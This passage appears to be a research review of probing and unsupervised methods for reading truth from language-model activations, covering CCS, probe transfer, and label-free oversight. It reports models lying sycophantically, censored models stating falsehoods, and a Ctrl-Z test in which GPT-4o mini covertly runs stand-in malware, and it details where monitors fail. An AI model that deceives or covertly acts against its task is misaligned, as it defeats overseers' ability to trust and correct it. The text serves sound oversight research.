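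The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns the adjusted activations φ into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ·φ + b),

where σ squeezes any number into that range, and training chooses the direction θ and the offset b. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

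L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²,

where p₊ is the score of the "Yes" text and p₋ the score of the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second term pushes the lower score toward 0, so that the probe can't simply give everything 0.5.

| Pair | p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
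| Opposite and confident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both probably true | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The CCS loss is the same whether a statement and its negation score 0.1 and 0.9 or 0.9 and 0.1. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues used gold labels to pick the more accurate of the two ways to label the groups when they reported results, though they also describe how one could in principle decide without gold labels.

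CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten sets of questions and five models that are now long out of date. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, with their outputs adjusted so that each answer was equally common. A linear probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Most of the questions were about a text in the prompt, such as whether a review was positive, so they tested little recall and no long reasoning.

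In one model, a prompt that began with wrong answers to other questions cut the accuracy of its direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80%. But Burns and colleagues noticed that the model behaved much the same when those earlier answers were correct, so its accuracy may have dropped only because the prompt was unfamiliar. The result therefore doesn't establish that CCS recovered knowledge from a misled model.

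They also tried a method that ignores consistency and finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most (the top principal component). It scored 70.1%, almost as high as CCS, which suggests that CCS is accurate mostly because truth is salient in these datasets.

### Other features that fit the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe gives the "Yes" text a score of 1 and the "No" text a score of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The scores always add up to 1 and the lower one is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0, just as they would be for a perfect truth probe.

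Their second theorem uses a slightly corrected version of the loss. Swapping a probe's two scores on any set of questions leaves this loss unchanged, so any probe can be altered to produce any other classification of the questions with the same loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could express them or that training would find them. For example, a model's activations may contain no usable trace of how many letters a question has. In practice, CCS finds different features depending on which ones are salient, so the team added distracting features to see whether the probes would detect those.

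The main model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A randomly chosen half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana", and the other half ended with "Shed". CCS fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

A probe can learn to predict the added word even though both texts in a pair end with the same word, which should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this with features that combine the added word with the label. Suppose the activations contain a feature that is on for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and off for the other two combinations. In every pair, it is on for one text and off for the other, as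 a feature for truth would be. A probe that reads this feature has a very low loss but predicts only the added word.

In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues added a remark such as "Alice thinks it is positive" to prompts containing a review, choosing her opinion at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. They may have tracked whether two sentiment words in the prompt matched rather than what Alice believed, since the team points out that both would give the same result.

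A subtler version never stated Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The prompt showed her classifying texts correctly by topic, except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answer as Alice about companies but did well on other topics. Someone who spot-checked only the other topics would have thought those probes were reliable.

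Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same trouble even if they use more rules of logic. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be largely consistent. Burns has suggested that such features may be few enough to list and check. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, but their experiments don't show how many.

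### Removing distractions

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalization, averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. Truth should largely cancel out of that average, because one text is true and the other false, while a word that appears in both remains. The method then groups pairs with similar averages and applies the usual subtraction within each group. If one group contains the "Banana" prompts and another the "Shed" prompts, the word no longer distinguishes pairs within a group.

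The table gives accuracy on film reviews for Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with cluster normalization | Probe with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |

The method recovers more than half of the lost accuracy in both cases. The original problem may be somewhat less severe than Farquhar and colleagues reported. On Mistral-7B, few probes followed Alice's stated opinion, although most did no better than chance on the reviews. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the problem in the companies experiment on three models, where ordinary CCS remained accurate.

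The wording of the prompt also changes the result, and cluster normalization did not fix this. On a set of true and false claims that included common misconceptions, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt introduced the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. Clustering changed these figures by at most one point, because there was no distraction to remove. Without labels, nobody could tell which prompt came closer to the model's own knowledge.

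The method also works only if the distraction divides the questions into recognizable groups. A misconception the model learned from its training text probably doesn't do that, because the model's activations for it may look like those for any other claim it treats as true.

### Transfer from one subject to another

Gold labels solve the identification problem by specifying which feature the probe should find. A probe trained on them can still give a signal on unlabelled questions outside its training set, so its value to an overseer depends on how well it transfers to subjects where nobody has labels.

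In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They used seven sets of questions and three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on the general-knowledge sets TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions. Probes trained on biology or on either of two sets of mathematics word problems mostly failed outside their own subject, and probes trained on other subjects failed on those questions.

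The probes also pointed in different directions. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 for the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes. When the team forced each probe to use as few of the 3,584 activation dimensions as possible, most pairs shared under 15% of the dimensions they used, while those two shared over 30%. A probe trained on six subjects didn't work well on the seventh, and neither did a more complex classifier.

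The team then tried to make the probes safe to use on an unfamiliar subject by raising the score an answer needed to be accepted. They aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard calibration | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Calibration for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

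The 80th percentile is more worrying. In a fifth of the trials, the default threshold accepted at least 69% of the wrong answers, and an overseer without labels couldn't tell whether a new subject was one of those cases. The most cautious method met the target but rejected three quarters of the right answers.

### The evidence for wider transfer

Other researchers found truth directions that generalize much further. Marks and Tegmark reported transfer between topics and between sentence structures. Probes trained on affirmative statements are known to fail on negated ones, and *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger and colleagues, proposes two directions that together separate true from false statements of both kinds.

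Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the trouble with negation to weak models. They trained probes on plain statements in six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a low bar, but the probes clearly did better on stronger models. Probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". On an untrained control model with random parameters, AUROC was 0.50–0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

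Much of this evidence comes from short factual statements that the model didn't write. Azizian and colleagues instead scored a model's own answers, some of which came at the end of a calculation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used prewritten statements but varied how much work they took to check. Some were plain facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Others required counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, or doing one to three arithmetic operations, as in "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13."

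These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read at layer 25 of 32 with no instruction in the prompt:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | Facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Counting over five cities | The same task | 0.82 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Two arithmetic operations | Three arithmetic operations | below 0.65 |

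How well a probe works on new questions seems to depend more on how many steps the questions take than on whether they're about cities or numbers. A probe trained on simple sums works almost perfectly on geography, but one trained on a counting task is barely better than chance on a longer version of the same task. Longer tasks also make longer sentences, though, and the experiment didn't rule out an effect of sentence length.

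The results also depend on which layer researchers read. True and false statements became separable in the early to middle layers for facts and much later for arithmetic. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain facts had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. By the middle layers it ranked them correctly. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions found by Bürger and colleagues belong to a transitional stage of processing, since both are about equally strong at the layer Bürger's team studied.

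### One direction or many

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both camps are partly right, because activations contain some truth directions that work in almost every domain and others that work in only one. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and everyday ethics, and a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. The logical statements were short, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C", and a model may recognize them without working anything out.

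The same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model answers a science or mathematics question and then changes its answer to match a user who claims expertise. The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to contribute to the low score. Probes for the other types of truth (excluding ethics) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B model before that training, compared with 0.62 after it.

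Yet one linear probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. So there is a direction that works in all these domains, but training on a single domain doesn't find it. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on all seven of their subjects was only slightly worse than seven separate ones. Both teams needed labels from the hard domain to get good results there, so their disagreement matters less to an overseer than it might seem.

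Ying and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that probes at nearly right angles must read different things. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. Two probes can disagree about the directions that hardly vary and still give almost identical scores. A fairer comparison of probes a and b weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

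cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose there are two directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83.

The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The 98% is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe that correlates with a nearly perfect one is bound to do well. But the result means that the low cosines measured by Azizian and colleagues probably overstate how separate their subjects are. It doesn't affect the transfer failures they measured directly.

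### Statements a model wrote itself

Many probing experiments use true and false sentences made from templates. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, object that random substitutions produce falsehoods no model would write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe may then detect only that a sentence is odd, which does little to help catch plausible errors.

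A replication of an earlier experiment by Azaria and Mitchell used a small non-linear classifier to judge whether sentences were true from the activations of OPT-6.7B. On template sentences about topics outside its training set, the classifier was 71% accurate at its best layer, the 20th. At the same layer, it was only 60% accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Its ranking of true sentences above false ones held up better, with an AUROC of 0.72. Much of the accuracy was lost because the best threshold for "true" had moved from the usual 0.5 to about 0.89. Finding the new threshold, or discovering that a later layer now worked better, required labels for the generated sentences.

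*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines probes that seem to distinguish deductive from other reasoning. When each type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, a probe can score well just by recognizing the benchmark. A truth probe can likewise score well by recognizing style or source if these differ between its true and false examples.

### Probes on step-by-step solutions

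Recent experiments have moved from single statements to whole solutions. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a linear probe on 100 labelled mathematics solutions and used it to predict whether other solutions reached the right answer. On 200 new problems for Qwen2.5-3B, it compared with other signals as follows:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
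| Labelled probe | 0.95 |
| Self-agreement over five samples | 0.82 |
| CCS | 0.72 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.72 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.67 |

The labelled probe and CCS use the same activations, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.72 shows how much labels can help. The labelled probe scored lower, between 0.72 and 0.85, for the other four models with results on new problems.

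Despite its high AUROC, the probe wasn't good at choosing answers. Yuan and colleagues generated 12 solutions to each problem with Qwen2.5-3B and kept the one the probe rated best. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With the 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. This is probably because the probe partly measures how hard a problem is, which helps to rank solutions to different problems but not solutions to the same one. On the 14B model, the average error score was 0.50 for wrong solutions and 0.45 for right solutions to the same problem.

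The team also removed the "error" direction from the activations while the model was writing. Accuracy changed by −6 to +4 points, so the direction mostly reflects errors rather than causing them. They did not train a model to improve its probe score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signal would stay reliable if used as a training target.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied which errors a probe misses. They used two Qwen3 reasoning models on hard mathematics problems. They had the model continue from many points in each wrong solution, usually eight times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. This let them distinguish solutions to problems the model could hardly ever solve, solutions in which it could still reach the right answer throughout, and solutions that one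 step had ruined.

The probe trained with labels had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77–0.78, so the activations added little. With the 8B model, the probe gave a probability of at least 50% of being correct to 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined, and to 47% of those in which the right answer had stayed within reach. It missed about as many failures on problems beyond the model's ability as it did ruined solutions.

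This pattern depends on how the probe is trained. A probe trained on the same layers with a different method, which also used the success rates of the continuations, tended to rate ruined solutions as less likely to be correct. But no single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that predicted a late step from the solution's length alone.

### Why a probe catches some errors and misses others

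Burns and colleagues named two conditions for their method to work. The model must be able to judge whether a text is true, and it must do so while reading the text. Both conditions are easily met when the text is a false statement about a familiar fact. For example, the claim that Paris is in Australia conflicts with something the model has stored, and that conflict can show up in the activations without further work.

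A sign error in the middle of a derivation may not show in the model's activations. The next line can follow correctly from the wrong one, and the error would show only if the model redid the calculation. This would explain why a probe that works on facts can miss a single error that makes a solution wrong, and why truth is hard to read from statements that take several operations to check.

If a model has learned a wrong date, nothing it has stored conflicts with the error. Tan and colleagues found that even probes trained on labelled data were less accurate on mistakes that a model repeats every time. A model working through a difficult derivation, by contrast, may abandon attempts and recheck its work, which leaves signs that a probe can use. These explanations fit the results but are inferences. A direct test would need to compare both types of error in the same model with the same probe.

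The divide between recall and calculation also appears in models' written reasoning. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) trained classifiers on features of the text in which models reasoned about their own confidence. The classifiers transferred between two mathematics benchmarks with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68, but performed at chance when transferred between calculation and recall.

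Probes do well when the evidence is in the prompt and checking an answer requires neither memory nor a long derivation. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained a linear probe to detect claims in a model's response that a source text didn't support. The probe used the activations of a second model as it read the source, the question and the response. With about 15,000 human-labelled responses for training, AUROC was 0.88–0.89 for four different reading models, compared with 0.42–0.73 when the models were asked directly. Because the probe doesn't use the activations of the model that wrote the response, it can also check responses from models whose internals are secret. However, it checks only whether the source supports a response, so a response that repeats a false source would pass.

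## Political claims, toxic comments and value statements

Farquhar and colleagues added stray words and invented opinions to film reviews to test whether truth probes would detect the wrong feature. Political and moral claims also have features that could mislead a probe. A sentence about taxes, for example, has a political slant as well as a truth value, and a model may recognize the slant more easily. Some political claims also have no agreed answer that a label-free signal could identify.

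Canavan and colleagues tested methods on both problems and on a third, training sets in which nearly every example has the same label. They tried label-free methods and easy-to-hard generalization, which means training a model on easy tasks with gold labels in the hope that what it learns carries over to harder tasks without them. No method reliably did well on any of the three problems.

### The models and methods

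The team used two base models, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Both date from 2024 and judged each claim without reasoning step by step, so the effects may differ in size in newer models.

The prompting methods scored a claim by how much more probable "True" was than "False" as the model's next word. One gave the model no examples, one gave it examples with random labels, and bootstrapping gave it examples with its own earlier labels. The other methods were probes, including CCS, the top principal component, and an easy-to-hard probe trained on gold labels for which of two numbers is larger.

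Like Burns and colleagues, the team used gold labels to decide which end of a label-free probe's scale meant "true", so the reported results for those probes are somewhat better than they would be in practice.

### When another feature is stronger than truth

In the first test, each GSM8K problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the model had to identify the right one. One version of the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which was picked at random from the two solutions. This remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When one solution had extra exclamation marks and question marks instead, most methods stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy. When one solution was in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2 points.

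Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. They did not measure salience separately, so this explanation partly restates the result. Unlike punctuation or tense, the professor's opinion is evidence about the correct answer. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, so a model that follows one may be making a reasonable inference that is of no use in this dataset.

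The second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two were unrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the political labels better. The only exceptions were ensembles of many probes, built from principal components.

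Missing knowledge may explain part of this. PolitiFact often checks claims about a particular vote or budget figure, which an 8-billion-parameter model may never have stored. But a model that only lacked the facts would give answers unrelated to either label, and these answers followed politics, although the prompt clearly asked about facts.

The third test used comments from news sites. When the task was to identify toxic comments, the methods mostly labeled toxicity as intended. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. ICM may have succeeded at predicting which replies people find helpful partly because helpfulness was already prominent in the data on those replies.

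The prompt's instruction was therefore often too weak to pick out the less prominent feature. An overseer might notice this on LIAR by checking whether the statements labeled "true" came mostly from one political side. But the overseer would already have to suspect politics, and the result would be hard to interpret on real data, where one side may have made more false statements than the other. The check also wouldn't help with a feature that people can't recognize.

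### Training sets with few examples of one kind

An overseer who wants to catch rare misconduct will mostly have examples of good behavior. This should be a problem for CCS and similar probes, because they first center the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, subtracting each group's own average.

Suppose a model's activations contain a truth feature that is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If half the claims are correct, the feature averages 0 across the "Yes" texts, so subtracting the average leaves it unchanged. If 99% are correct, the average is 0.98, so the feature shrinks to 0.02 for the correct claims and becomes −1.98 for the few wrong ones. If every claim is correct, the feature disappears, and the same should happen if every claim is wrong.

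On GSM8K, this prediction held for correct solutions but not for wrong ones. Training only on correct solutions made CCS and the principal-component probe much worse. Training only on wrong solutions left them about as good as training on a balanced set, or better, which surprised the team. One possible reason is that wrong solutions differ in how wrong they look to the model, which would leave some variation for a probe to find.

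A more realistic test, Ctrl-Z, used sequences of ten computer commands. GPT-4o mini wrote most of them, either while doing an assigned task honestly or while secretly trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on a set in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It was trained only on the easy task, comparing numbers, so the share of safe examples didn't affect it. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS with a balanced training set reached 0.75. Without labels, an overseer would have no obvious way to tell which result to expect.

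In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, Canavan and colleagues report that the methods did poorly even on the balanced set, partly because of salient features such as length. A weaker model had also written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could gain some accuracy by recognizing that model's style, without detecting malice.

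### As confident about values as about sums

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no objective answer, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. Canavan and colleagues wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones and intermediate scores for the political claims. They used the larger model and measured relative confidence, defined as

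R = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G is the set of scores on mathematics, P is the set of scores on politics, Var is the variance, and μ is the average score of each set.

If both sets have the same average and the mathematics scores have nine times the variance, R is 0.9, which is close to the ideal. If the averages and variances are both equal, R is 0.5. R can also be low because the averages differ. If each set has a variance of 1 and the averages are 6 points apart, R is only 0.05.

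Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6. If the political and mathematics scores had equal averages, the standard deviation of the political scores would be at least 80% of that of the mathematics scores. An overseer therefore couldn't use the scores to find the questions that had no definite answer.

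The methods failed in different ways. CCS mainly separated mathematics from politics, a distinction that is easy to detect but irrelevant to the task. Bootstrapping ranked the mathematics solutions well but marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels predict one another very well because they follow political slant, so a check based on mutual predictability would have wrongly favored them.

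For comparison, the team also trained a probe with gold labels and a target score of 0.5 for political claims. It did well, so the activations contain enough information to treat the two kinds of question differently. But the probe may have learned only to recognize political text, so this test can't show whether a model distinguishes a question without an answer from a factual question on the same subject.

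### Combining probes and adding easy tasks

If truth isn't the most salient feature, it may still be the second or the tenth. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components. In one version, they reversed each new probe's scores before adding it to the ensemble, unless it agreed with the existing probes on more than half of the examples. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out, but if most of them follow politics, the consensus will too.

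The other version weighted each probe by its performance on an easy task with gold labels. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task received about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. The team also trained single probes both to minimize the CCS loss on the hard questions and to match the gold labels on the easy ones.

These combinations sometimes helped, but none did so reliably. Ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness on LIAR but did not solve the problem on the news comments. Bootstrapping avoided the distraction on the news comments but not on LIAR, so an overseer would need labels to know which method to use on which dataset. Cluster normalization had recovered much of the accuracy lost to Alice's opinion in film reviews, but it made no appreciable difference when a professor gave an opinion on mathematics.

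Canavan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and mixing school mathematics with politics is artificial. A rough classifier could be used to rebalance a lopsided training set, though it might itself follow a distracting feature. They did not consider more sophisticated consistency rules or models that deliberately interfere with the check. They also did not use any of the scores as a reward, so the experiments show how often the signals are right but not whether they would stay accurate if a model were trained on them.

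They worry most that nobody would notice such failures until they had caused harm. A method could pass the usual tests on GSM8K, then follow the wrong feature when used to find illegal behavior that people can't recognize.

### Facts that a model withholds

On LIAR, a stronger feature obscures the facts, which the model may not have learned well. On other political questions, developers have trained a model to withhold an answer it has learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models from Chinese developers that often refuse to answer, change the subject or state falsehoods when asked about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

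The team generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To create an answer key, they asked GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times, kept facts that appeared in at least three answers, and had a Google model verify them. The key itself relies on agreement within and between models, so an error shared by both models could have entered it as a fact.

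Ten answers from the smaller Qwen3 model together contained 26% of the facts in the key, where a fact counted if more answers stated it than contradicted it. After the model was fine-tuned on general examples of honesty, its answers contained 73%. The examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the model must already have stored the additional facts. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, which suggests that part of the gain came from weakening the censorship rather than from encouraging honesty.

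The original models could also recognize their own falsehoods. When a model was shown its own answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, it judged nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't censored on these topics. Asking for a confession worked less well, and the smaller model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. Probes trained on unrelated text detected falsehoods about as well as the smaller model's judgments of its own answers, but less well than the larger model's. These accuracy figures exclude answers on which the measures of honesty disagreed, so accuracy on all answers would probably be lower.

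Self-agreement would often fail here, because if a model usually gives the censored answer and only occasionally the true one, the censored answer would win a majority vote. But this error differs from a wrongly learned date because the model also stores the true answer, which conflicts with the false one, and asking in another way can reveal the conflict. Some of the techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though none removed every falsehood.

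### Whether coherence can justify a value

A question of value may have no true answer for a model to store or for a distraction to obscure. On one view, a coherent set of answers to such questions shows only the opinions of the model, or of the people whose writing it learned from. The bootstrapping result fits this view well, because the labels followed one political outlook, and a model trained on different texts might have favored the opposite outlook just as consistently.

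On another view, coherence is part of how anyone justifies a value. The philosopher John Rawls called this method of justification reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. People start with considered judgments, which they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that explain those judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they may revise either one, and they continue until the principles and judgments fit together.

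Suppose someone believes it is always right to save the most lives, but also that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. They could qualify the principle or change their mind about the bridge. In the wide version of the method, which Rawls preferred, they would also consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

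If this view is right, coherence plays a different role here than in mathematics, where agreement is evidence for an answer that is correct independently of it. In reflective equilibrium, a belief's fit with everything else a person thinks is part of what justifies it. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject describes this as an account of justification rather than of truth. A fully coherent moral outlook could therefore still be false, if there are moral truths.

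The second view also makes it less obvious that every value claim should get an intermediate score. The claim that slavery is wrong fits with almost everything else most people now believe, so a score of 0.5 would understate its support. An intermediate score seems better for a claim about gun rights that fits well with each of two opposing outlooks.

Qiu and colleagues use slavery as an example of how coherence can correct values. They argue that people recognized slavery as immoral because it was inconsistent with innate human rights. This is plausible, but a defender of slavery could have removed the same inconsistency by denying that everyone has those rights, so the inconsistency alone doesn't determine which belief has to change.

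### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure that a computer can run. A person has a set of commitments, meaning claims they accept, and a theory made up of principles. The model scores each combination by

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more claims, and faithfulness is higher when the person keeps more of their initial commitments. The program picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until neither changes.

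In their example, principle P implies a, b, c and not-d, and principle Q implies c, d, e and not-b. The principles contradict each other on b and d, so a consistent theory can't contain both.

| Initial commitments | Principle in the best final state |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | P |
| Q, a, b, c | P, and the person gives up Q |
| a, b, c, d, e | P or Q, equally good |
| a, b, c, not-d, e | P, and the person gives up e |

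Three of the four starting points lead to the same result. In the second row, the process resolves a contradiction. In the third row, P and Q are equally good, a tie that a coherence score can't break, and a random choice along the way decides which one the person ends up with.

The process also doesn't always find the best state. It did so in 95% of 500 runs with random initial commitments, and in 88% of another 500 with the four sets in the table and random weights. Beisbart and colleagues note that nobody has settled what the weights should be. More weight on faithfulness makes the method more conservative, so the complaint that reflective equilibrium merely preserves prejudice may be fair under some weights but not others. ICM's designers faced a similar choice when they decided how much weight to give predictability relative to contradictions.

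### Different equilibria

The standard objection is that people who start from different judgments can reach different equilibria, each coherent. This may happen even when they share a starting point. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes a simulation in which each agent considers one case at a time. When an intuition conflicts with a principle, the agent can ignore the intuition, set the case aside, change the principle, or change how strictly the principle applies.

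Every agent reached an equilibrium, but different agents tended to reach different ones. Giving them the same initial principles, shared intuitions and similar ways of handling conflicts limited the divergence but did not reliably prevent it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their simplifications to make convergence easier, so they expect real people working alone to do no better. They conclude that when communities agree, interaction between their members probably contributes to the agreement.

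The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that a careful search for equilibrium doesn't automatically justify its result. Two people who disagree can find where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice there. If neither choice was better, the two views may be equally justified, which Scanlon regards as pluralism rather than relativism. Rawls later gave a more political answer, that people with different moral outlooks can support the same basic principles for different reasons.

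These replies help less with the label-free methods in use now. Tracing a disagreement requires knowing the reasons behind each step, but ICM and bootstrapping produce only lists of labels. If two coherent lists favor opposite parties, an overseer can't tell from the lists which one to choose. A method that recorded arguments and revisions would at least allow Scanlon's kind of comparison.

Richard Brandt also objected that the method gives no reason to think the initial judgments are credible, so its result may be no more than coherent fiction. Someone who starts with an unshakeable belief that random killing is a duty might still hold it at the end. Defenders reply that wide reflection exposes each judgment to every relevant argument and theory. They add that a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism can also follow scientific procedure and reach an absurd result. The reply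 is fair, but in making it they concede that coherence can't make up for a bad enough start, which is much the same point Lewis made about witnesses.

The philosopher Norman Daniels added the requirement that background theories have some support that doesn't come from the judgments they are supposed to back up, because otherwise the wider agreement adds nothing. This is especially hard for a single model to meet. In ICM, one model both proposes the labels and makes the predictions used to score them, so a good fit may only repeat what the model already favored.

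Qiu and colleagues suggest measuring coherence with a model trained for good values, because behavior such as deception would be hard to predict and score badly. That might work well for values people already agree on, but for contested values, the people who train that model will already have decided which answers score well.

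## Comparing several models' answers: peer prediction

Peer prediction compares answers from several models, whereas ICM relies on a single model. An answer gets a high score if it helps to predict what the other models answered. Economists devised the method to get people to report honestly when nobody can check their reports.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

An online shop that pays for reviews can't check whether a buyer liked a product. It could pay buyers whose reviews match the next buyer's, but this would tempt some to lie. Suppose 80% of products are good, good ones please 80% of buyers, and bad ones please 30%. A disappointed buyer should still expect a 57% chance that the next buyer will be pleased, because most products are good. A dishonest positive review from the disappointed buyer would therefore be more likely to match than an honest negative one.

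Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a payment that avoids this problem. The shop uses each buyer's report to update its forecast of another buyer's report, then pays the first buyer according to the forecast's accuracy. It can measure accuracy by the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. In the example, a negative review leads to a forecast of 57% for a positive one, and a positive review to a forecast of 76%. The disappointed buyer believes that 57% is right, so they expect a score of −0.68 if they report honestly and −0.77 if they lie.

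Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, which means each person does best by being honest if everyone else is. But there can be other equilibria. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* gives the example of a group that agrees to always report "blue". If every buyer in the shop reports satisfaction, each scores −0.28, which is better than the average of −0.59 for honest reports.

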